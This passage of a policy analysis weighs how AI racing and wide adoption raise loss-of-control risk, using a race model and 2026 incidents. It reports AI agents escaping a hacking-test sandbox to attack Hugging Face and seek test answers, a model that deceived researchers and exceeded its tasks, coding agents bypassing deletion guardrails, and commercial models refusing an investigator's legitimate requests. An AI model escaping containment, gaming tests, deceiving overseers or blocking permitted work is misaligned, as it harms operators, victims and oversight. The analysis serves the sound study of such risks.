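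If a government instead pays for schools and clinics to use a monitored service that anyone can already rent, it adds almost no risk of mass-casualty misuse. Most of the new users are novices without harmful intent, and a determined attacker already had access. The larger worry is the one from Binance, that somebody will turn the clinics' own AI tools against them.

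## Estimating how much racing raises loss-of-control risk

The aim is to estimate how much competition adds to loss-of-control risk, beyond the risk of building the same systems without a rival. The evidence consists of a mathematical model of a race, arguments about how haste affects safety work, and a few events from 2026. Assessors of misuse can draw on a laboratory trial, several sets of forecasts and a count of real attacks, but nothing comparable exists for racing because nobody can randomly assign AI developers to compete or not.

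### A model of developers in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's level of safety, because its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

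A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

A lead can be read as time, where 1 is the head start a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If full precautions would take ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months.

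In one version of the model, everyone knows everyone's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then has two options:

- If it overtakes, it expects a payoff of just under s − Δ, its chance of building an AI that works.
- If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works times what that success is worth to a rival.

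Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that keeps it in first place, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The chance of disaster is then 1 − Δ/e, or zero if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The second team then has nothing to gain by overtaking. It could win by cutting its safety to 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. If it waits, the leader has a 50% chance of success, and the second team values that success at 0.6, so its expected payoff is also 0.3.

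| Leader's lead | Disaster at enmity 1 | Disaster at enmity 0.4 | Disaster at enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0% | 0% |

At an enmity of 1, the leader can take only the precautions that its lead covers, which is two months' worth out of ten. Against a less hostile rival, it can take more, because the rival would rather see the leader succeed than win with a much more dangerous system.

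The formula also implies that a country's position matters as much as its effort. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. It falls to 60% if the leader doubles its lead. If the follower draws level instead, the chance rises to 100%, then returns to 80% if the follower pulls ahead by 0.2. If both speed up equally, the gap and the risk stay the same. The American case for a large lead does not apply to a government in third or fourth place.

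### More teams and more information

To study other cases, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range that starts at zero. The wider the range, the more the race depends on capability rather than on cutting corners on safety. They then compare races in which teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's, including their own. The last case is plausible because a developer may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the remaining problems are.

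Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and the range is twice the gain from dropping all precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When all capabilities are public, this is because the gap between first and second place tends to shrink as more teams join. Here the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

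The danger also tends to rise as teams know more about capabilities. A leader that can see a rival close behind will take risks, however strong both of them are. In the model, it is always safest for no team to know any team's capability, including its own. But knowing only one's own capability is sometimes more dangerous than knowing everyone's. With two teams, a range of 1 and an enmity of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 52% if each team knows only its own capability and 35% if both capabilities are public. The model varies only information about capability, so these results don't count against openness about safety practices.

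The number of teams matters for national strategy because the racing teams are usually companies. A government that merged its leading developers into one project would reduce the number of teams at home, but it might also raise enmity abroad. In the model, either change could outweigh the other.

### What the model leaves out

All the risk in the model comes from racing, because total safety removes all danger and teams with no enmity choose total safety. The model therefore can't separate the risk of racing from the risk of building AI at all. To separate them, we can assume that even total safety leaves a 10% chance of disaster, so that the winner's AI works with probability 0.9s instead of s. Both of the second team's options lose a tenth of their value, so its decision doesn't change and the leader chooses the same s. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the chance of disaster is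 then 55%, of which 10 percentage points come from building the system at all and 45 from racing.

The 10% figure is invented, and researchers disagree widely about the real one. This disagreement matters less for the choice of strategy than it may seem. If the real figure were 50%, racing would add 25 percentage points of risk instead of 45, because the project would start with a smaller chance of success for haste to reduce.

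The model assigns capability by chance, whereas a government decides how much to invest and can provoke a rival into investing too. It also gives the race a single end point, although a developer that handled one generation of AI safely could still lose control of the next. It leaves out courts, customers, regulators and employees who might resign, so nobody outside the race can reward caution or punish recklessness. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that teams could differ in enmity, and could be unsure of each other's capabilities or of how safe their own systems are.

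The percentages are therefore illustrations. Nobody knows how to measure enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic, let alone between Washington and Beijing. The model does provide a list of things to look for: how long the lead is, how much time precautions take, how badly each side wants the other to fail, and how many developers are close to the front.

### The case that racing raises the risk

In the model, racing is dangerous because developers choose fewer precautions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing would make the remaining precautions less effective. Much safety research measures danger, for example by testing whether an AI system can deceive people or has goals its makers did not intend. They borrow a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as it can handle systems more capable than the one it has built. Tests can show a developer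 that it is about to build a system it can't handle, but this is of little use if competition prevents it from stopping.

Their other technical argument is that racing leaves less time to study each generation of AI. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one arrives. With 100 people working on safety and twelve months between generations, each generation gets 1,200 person-months of study. At double speed it gets 600, unless the developer also doubles its safety staff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to push people and computing power towards making systems more capable instead.

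Some protection has to come from outside the laboratory, through legislation and through negotiation between rival governments, both of which take time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect a race to make both harder by encouraging secrecy and discouraging American and Chinese researchers from working together on safety. The paper covers several dangers, including war between rivals, but these arguments apply directly to loss of control.

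Rendall and colleagues also warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. This is a good reason to worry about having many developers at the frontier, but a weaker reason to worry about racing, since five unhurried developers could make the same mistakes. Haste adds to this risk only to the extent that it raises each developer's 10% chance of error.

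Whether a country should still race depends on how its rival responds. Because of their safety arguments, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their prisoner's dilemma by cutting the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1. With that change alone, racing is still better for each country whatever the other does. They then cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, the same as when neither races, because they doubt that getting to AGI first would let a country dominate the others. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but with these payoffs it still never does worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races, and if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

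Their conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. If the rival would certainly race in response, but would race with probability p if the country held back, then racing yields 1 and holding back yields an expected 3(1 − p). Holding back is better when p is below two-thirds. If the rival's decision does not depend on what the country does, racing never does worse. The two-thirds threshold is only illustrative, because only the order of the payoffs is meaningful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, and consider such certainty unrealistic.

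Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, at least in its public statements and behaviour. They point out that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are largely absent, and that the United States itself has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. If they are right, an American decision to race would add its own risk and might also prompt China to race. A secret Chinese programme would weaken this argument, and China's public behaviour is poor evidence that none exists.

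### Whether a lead buys safety

Some people accept that AI could escape control and conclude that their country should race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* reportedly influenced American policymakers, wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". On this view, a lead would give the United States time for extra safety work at the critical moment, which a country without a lead would not have.

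The racing model supports this reply. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety rises in direct proportion to its lead. At any level of enmity up to 1, the leader can take full precautions if its lead is at least as long as the time they require. For example, a developer with a ten-month lead can complete precautions that take ten months.

But the leader turns its whole lead into precautions because it is assumed to care only about whether it wins and whether its AI works, so it gains nothing by finishing earlier or by a wider margin. A company that earns more by releasing sooner might take fewer precautions, and so might a government that wants the largest possible military advantage. Rendall and colleagues raise this doubt about the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system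 would be aligned.

A lead gives a developer time for safety work only if it comes from better research, more chips or a slower rival. A developer that gets ahead by skipping tests has a higher score but the same capability, so it loses the lead if it restores the tests.

A lead may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect followers to steal the leader's models or train their own on its outputs. If full precautions take ten months and enmity is 1, shrinking a lead from two months to one raises the chance of disaster from 80% to 90%. They add that if AI begins to improve AI very quickly, the resulting lead might be large, but it would come when control was unusually hard to keep.

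So the reply supports a frontier-first strategy only if the lead is real, lasts, and is used for precautions. A government could check how developers would use the lead by asking them to commit in advance to how much delay they would accept if a test went badly. The reply supports racing less well, because developers who race give up the caution that the lead is meant to allow.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

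The other reply is that safety researchers need frontier models, both to study and to help with the research. Results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher, and Google DeepMind expects AI to help people supervise later AI systems.

The racing model neither supports nor contradicts this reply, because it assumes that full precautions always take the same amount of time. Suppose frontier research cut that time from ten months to five. A two-month lead would then count as 0.4 instead of 0.2, and at an enmity of 1 the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%. If more capable systems instead needed twenty months of precautions, the same lead would count as 0.1 and the chance of disaster would rise to 90%.

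The reply therefore works if frontier progress reduces the resources needed for safety faster than it makes systems harder to control. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, which is some evidence that this condition does not currently hold.

Even where this reply holds, it justifies having frontier models to study but gives little reason to reach them quickly. A developer that spends twelve months with each generation learns more about it than one that spends six. AI assistants could make up the difference if developers assigned enough of them to safety. In the earlier example, moving twice as fast would require twice the safety labour per month, which AI might supply cheaply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that nobody knows how much labour the problem requires, so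 a developer should avoid a strategy that succeeds only if the amount is small.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had confined them to an isolated environment and switched off some of the safeguards used in customers' versions, so that it could measure their full ability. The models escaped, reached the internet and searched for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) wrote that all the evidence pointed to the models being extremely focused on a narrow testing goal.

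The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype, which did most of the damage and which OpenAI had never intended to release. According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), an independent review by METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

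Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers, saw credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into user accounts on other services and parts of OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI later deactivated the prototype and removed its researchers' access to it.

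This incident fits the definition of loss of control on a small scale, because the agents acted against their operator's intentions and nobody stopped them before they had broken into another company. Observers interviewed in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) called it the first real-world case of a scenario that researchers had long feared. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. The model had not been released, so a policy that covered only products on the market would not have applied to it.

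Hugging Face first asked commercial frontier models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its network.

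In this case, diffusion reduced the harm from a loss of control. The defenders needed a capable model that would answer their requests immediately, but the open-weight model was only one of several ways to get that. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for trusted defenders, and having such access in advance might have worked just as well.

### Racing, or only frontier development?

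The incident is strong evidence that frontier development can cause a loss of control. It is harder to tell whether racing made the incident more likely, as some details suggest that it did and others suggest that it did not.

Some of them look like the work of a company in a hurry. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. Axios quotes OpenAI's conclusion that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This resembles the situation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, in which development continues despite a warning.

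The precautions that OpenAI added afterwards used substantial computing power and slowed its research, which gives competitors a motive to do without them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of that used by the activity being monitored. Before July, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had left some tests and training runs unmonitored. It said its first new controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

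Other details would look the same at a developer with no competitors. The models were taking a test of dangerous abilities, which a careful developer would also want to run, and measuring those abilities requires removing some safeguards. Staff can also misread an alert when they are not rushed. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for reaching a goal by methods it had not intended, a familiar flaw in AI training that a slower pace would not automatically remove.

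Anthropic and Meta have both reported that their models hacked real systems during testing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the Anthropic models did not escape their test environment; somebody had accidentally given them internet access. These reports show that the problem extends beyond one company, but they do not isolate its cause, because all three companies work at or near the frontier and also compete.

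A better test would compare how often such incidents happen at developers under more and less competitive pressure, but public records do not allow that. California and New York require companies to disclose a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to reveal this one. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time.

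METR has asked for deeper investigations into why AI agents misbehave. According to The Decoder, it wants independent researchers to be able to rerun the models, read complete records and interview staff. The interviews would be the most useful for estimating the effect of racing, because they could reveal whether the people who let the evaluation continue in June were worried about a deadline or simply did not understand what they were seeing. Until somebody finds out, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole incident to racing, which may well explain the missing monitoring but not the models' behaviour in the test.

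### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

The clearest evidence that competition weakens caution is a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy, published in 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, released in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

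Executives linked the change to competition. Semafor reported that one told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a company statement to Business Insider that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This reasoning almost exactly matches the racing model, in which a developer takes fewer precautions because a rival is close.

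In its official announcement, Anthropic (2026) put more weight on other problems, which a developer with no rivals would also have had. It wrote that its capability thresholds had proved hard to apply, because tests could no longer show that a model was safe but could not show that it was dangerous either. It added that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards in the old policy, such as protection against model theft by the most capable governments, which is impossible at present according to a RAND report.

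The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and, in certain circumstances, to let outside experts review them. The reports and reviews make it easier for outsiders to see when the company falls short, but they do not commit it to stopping. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, most recently in May.

Removing the commitment made a future pause less likely, but it does not prove that Anthropic has trained a model it would otherwise have held back. The case is good evidence that competition changes what developers will promise, but weaker evidence about how much risk they have taken as a result.

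### OpenAI's pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decisions in the following months suggest the opposite. In August it stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It had also concluded that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. Anthropic had just said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

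The slowdown was short. OpenAI identified the possible danger on 7 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against misuse, on 3 September. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get access first so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI also announced that the model surpassed Anthropic's best, so the competition was clearly continuing.

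A few weeks later OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the tasks they gave it. People had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. OpenAI gave up that commercial advantage because of signs of misalignment, whereas a simple account of racing would predict that it would release the model anyway.

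Shelving a model protects customers but does less to reduce the danger inside the company. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released either. The August pause in training is more relevant to loss of control because it applied to systems still in development. The delay to the product line was also modest. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

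Taken literally, the racing model implies that two nearly level developers, each eager to beat the other, will take almost no precautions, yet OpenAI slowed down. It probably did so because of pressure from people the model leaves out. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face incident, and both developers were preparing to sell shares to the public. The pause also followed an embarrassing failure, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would have accepted the same delay without one.

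These cases suggest that racing raises loss-of-control risk, but by less than the model's percentages imply. Competition led one developer to withdraw a promise to pause, while another accepted delays despite competition. Neither case provides a figure in percentage points. Both involve companies in the same country, so they are better evidence about commercial rivalry than about rivalry between states.

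National strategy affects that commercial rivalry. Anthropic said one reason it changed the policy was that governments had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. A government that tells its developers to win, and declines to regulate them for fear of falling behind, removes some of the outside pressure that makes caution worthwhile, even if it spends nothing on frontier AI. A government that funds frontier research but requires every developer to stop after a failed safety test would remove much of the advantage developers could gain over domestic rivals by skimping on safety, though they would still be tempted to match a foreign rival that has no such rule.

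## Checking whether wide adoption also causes loss of control

A rule that makes developers stop after a failed safety test doesn't bind their customers. People who rent or download a model decide which files it may delete, which payments it may make and whether anybody watches it. If enough of them decide badly, diffusion adds its own loss-of-control risk, shown as b in the table of added harms. If b is as large as the loss-of-control risk that racing would have added, a country that switches from racing to diffusion does not reduce the risk of loss of control.

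Diffusion could cause loss of control if operators are careless, if models that nobody can withdraw turn out to have faults, if people release agents on purpose, or if institutions gradually hand over their decisions to AI.

### The least careful operator

Suppose several companies each consider letting an AI agent trade on the electricity market without human approval. Doing this is worth −10 to society on an invented scale, but nobody knows that. Each company estimates the value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A company goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which means overestimating the value by more than one standard deviation. The chance of that is about 16%. With five companies judging independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%.

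The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this pattern the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, even if all of them mean well. If the five companies decided by majority vote, the chance of going ahead would be about 3%.

Real companies don't judge independently, since many read the same developer's safety documents. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance would fall back to 16%, although all five would then go ahead together. The curse also matters less when an agent's mistakes hurt only the company that runs it. If twenty firms each lose their own database, the total loss depends on how careful firms are on average. The least careful operator sets the risk for everyone only if a single deployment can do damage that others can't contain, for instance to a shared power grid.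 The number of firms that give agents that kind of access is therefore a better measure of this shared risk than the number that use AI.

Competition can make adopters careless, as it can developers. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that competition is pushing AI into use faster than people can control it. One of its examples, the Hugging Face incident, began in a developer's own test, so it is better evidence about developers than about adopters. But the pressure on adopters is plausible, and governments would add to it by setting adoption targets without asking about supervision.

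### What deployed agents have done so far

The largest collection of cases comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts with a screenshot of an AI conversation or a link to one. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as openly ignoring an instruction. In 183,420 transcripts, they found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, after merging duplicate reports and excluding incidents that scored below 5 out of 9 on their rubric.

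Incidents per month rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Growing use of agents might explain it, but posts on X can't be used to count how many agents people were running. The search terms selected posts about scheming, so 698 out of 183,420, or 0.4%, is not a failure rate. People can also fake screenshots, though not shared links.

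The centre also runs the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 in all, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). These figures also rely on users' posts on X, as The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) notes. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident on 21 July may have prompted people to post about their own agents. Assessors should also avoid adding databases together, because the same incidents can be counted twice. For example, the OECD's incident monitor has a new entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), which repeats the observatory's July count.

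Most of the known harm is modest. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents, but they found coding agents that bypassed guardrails against deleting files and deleted important ones. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a worse case from April 2026. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the records of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, taking it down for 30 hours. In July, the investor Matt Shumer reported that an OpenAI agent had deleted most of the files in his home directory during a clean-up, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users*. Both agents seem to have made mistakes, and neither report describes an agent resisting its user.

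Deliberate cases are more relevant to severe loss of control. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something, and in five its deception could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

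The 44 cases are not a representative sample. The compilers found 18 in their own tests of models' abilities and took 24 from public documents, 21 of which came from Anthropic's reports on its models. Two companies supplied the other two anonymously. A company that publishes more will look worse in such a list, and the compilers cannot rule out that companies missed or kept quiet about much more severe incidents. Public counts may be far too low. *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

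Every model identified in these accounts came from Anthropic or OpenAI. The best-documented failures therefore involve leading developers' models used by ordinary customers, and both frontier development and diffusion contributed to them. They provide little evidence about agents built on older or open-weight models.

### Wars outside the great powers

War could give operators a strong reason to be careless. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026), Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang look at civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states or armed groups, which they think researchers have neglected in favour of a clash between great powers. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since the data begin in 1946.

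They describe three ways in which such wars could lead to loss of control:

- Commanders short of time may put a system into use before anyone has made sure that it is aligned.
- A government worn down by a long war may use AI in place of intelligence officers and administrators, which would give a misaligned system more information and more authority.
- Outsiders may be unable to see that a system in a war zone has gone wrong, to establish that AI was the cause, or to get in and switch it off.

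Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper. For terrorism, they break the risk into factors, such as how often people attempt attacks and how often those attacks succeed. They don't do this for loss of control because the result would look more precise than the evidence allows. They also give substantial counterarguments: commanders may prefer predictable systems when a failure could be disastrous, making systems safe may reduce performance only slightly, and satellite imagery could make war zones easier to observe. They are also unsure whether war adds more pressure than ordinary competition over AI will.

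The whole argument depends on smaller states or armed groups getting highly capable AI, which they could do through open-weight releases, for example. The paper therefore gives an assessor a reason to look at who receives AI systems during a war, but it doesn't provide a figure to add to b.

### Faults that nobody can recall

A developer that finds a fault in a hosted model can correct it for every customer or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, the developer can only publish a corrected version and ask people to install it. If 100,000 organisations run the model and 95% of them update, 5,000 still have the faulty version. Other companies may also have built products on the old weights, and their customers may not know which model those products use.

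This problem differs from the misuse of open weights because a fault can persist through inattention, while misuse requires someone who wants to remove the model's safeguards. Suppose researchers discover, a year after a model's release, that during very long tasks it stops obeying instructions to halt. Every operator who misses the news would keep running an agent that might not stop when told to.

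A single developer can also decide alone to publish weights, so the unilateralist's curse applies in full. If ten developers could release a model with a certain ability and nine consider it unsafe, the tenth can still release it, and the other nine cannot reverse the release.

After an irrevocable release, the developer loses control of the copies, but each operator can normally still shut down its own, so the release is not in itself loss of control. Recall also wouldn't stop fast failures. The PocketOS agent ran on a hosted model, which can be recalled, but it did its damage in nine seconds. A bad update to a hosted model can also reach all customers at once. Recall protects best against faults that take a long time to do serious damage, provided someone discovers them.

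### Agents released on purpose

Some operators might want an agent to escape, like the person in the earlier example who tells an agent to copy itself and resist deletion. They would need weights to copy, machines to run them on, and money or stolen access to keep the machines running. A hosted model is a poor choice because its provider can stop every copy.

For now, the danger is limited by how well such an agent could survive. Some of the 44 catalogued incidents came close in severity to what an agent would need to set up a minimal rogue deployment, in which copies of it run outside its operators' control. But according to *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, surviving a determined effort to shut that deployment down appears to be well beyond the abilities the agents have displayed. A human accomplice could make survival easier by renting servers under a false name, passing identity checks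 and restarting the agent whenever someone deletes it. Deliberate release could therefore succeed with a weaker model than an unaided escape would require.

Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that misuse can enable misalignment by corrupting how people train a system. Someone who retrains an agent to ignore other people's shutdown commands may find that it ignores their own too.

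Nobody knows how many people would try this. If a model is widely downloaded, even a tiny share of the people who have it could be enough, as the many-actors formula implies. Releases meant to do serious harm don't count towards b, because the misuse estimate already covers them.

### Decisions that people cannot take back

People could also lose control without any system escaping. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that even incremental improvements in AI can weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

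The argument is that institutions serve people because they need them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, institutions need people less, and people lose a source of leverage that doesn't depend on anybody's goodwill. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Losses in one area can make it harder to resist losses in another, because people without earnings have less to spend on politics and AI-generated media may influence what they want from it. Handing each task or decision to AI can look sensible at the time, since an organisation that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this. For example, a ministry's AI could keep following the ministry's instructions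 after the ministry had stopped serving the public.

Tom Davidson, one of the main critics, replied in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes. He thinks the most convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. He argues that human owners of capital would still receive income after wages disappeared, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. Presidents and company heads with truthful AI advisers would see that they were losing power and have strong reason to prevent it. He guesses that, if alignment is solved, all humans being disempowered is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He adds that a slow process gives people time to respond, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a good thing.

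Defenders of the argument reply that formal ownership can outlast real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends them. But the example also gives a reason to doubt that control would be lost unnoticed, since English kings lost theirs through a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

That history better supports another critic, Jedlička (2026), who objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that feedback in such scenarios only makes matters worse, so society slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise against AI and to act on what they think it will do, much as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. The decline could then stall, reverse or turn into open conflict. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it doesn't guarantee that resistance would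 come in time, and strikes have little force once employers no longer need the strikers.

Davidson also tries to build the best case for the opposing view, that everyone could lose power, and this part of his notes is more troubling for a government that favours wide adoption. He imagines about 20 frontier companies, several rival blocs, and hundreds of firms adapting AI for particular markets, all gaining an advantage by using systems that are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Diffusion makes it less likely that a few people end up with all the power, but it may also make it harder to stop, because hundreds of competing firms would find it much harder to agree to do so than a handful of leaders might.

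This is the passive kind of loss of control, so an assessor should report it separately from b. Adoption figures are a poor measure of it because they don't show whether an institution could still take its decisions back. Suppose a tax office lets AI decide appeals, and the last staff trained to decide them without AI left five years ago. The office can't take those decisions back quickly, even if it has the legal right, whereas an office that kept enough trained staff could.

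### The case for worrying less about trailing models

Because open-weight models trail the frontier, a new way of losing control should usually appear first in a developer's own systems, which the developer can switch off. Researchers can then study the problem during the adaptation buffer, the time before freely available models can do the same. This argument is much less reassuring for paid services, which bring the leading developers' models straight to customers.

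Stronger systems may also be able to contain weaker ones. Defenders using this year's models could look for copies of an escaped agent built on last year's model and close the security holes it relies on. For this to work, defenders need access to the stronger systems during the attack, which Hugging Face lacked when commercial models refused its requests. The stronger systems must also be trustworthy. Otherwise, a government would be trying to contain an escaped agent with systems it may not be able to control either.

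Small failures can also warn of faults while the damage is still limited. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite an incident involving an AI agent from Replit, a maker of coding tools, that drew wide attention on X and forced the company to update the agent. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, provides a scale for classifying signs of loss of control. Level 0 means no signs, and Level 1 means signs only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the institute put three incidents from the summer of 2026 at Level 2. In one of them, a Claude agent manipulated people during a permitted test of its hacking abilities.

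That incident came from a test, not an ordinary customer, so wide adoption is not the only source of warnings. Customers' failures may also lead people to fix the wrong problem. A deleted database is a reason to keep better backups, but it is little help in understanding agents that conceal what they are doing. Such agents may be getting harder to catch. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. Even a clear warning is less useful for open-weight models, because their developers can't make anyone install a fix.

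### What would make trailing models as dangerous as frontier ones

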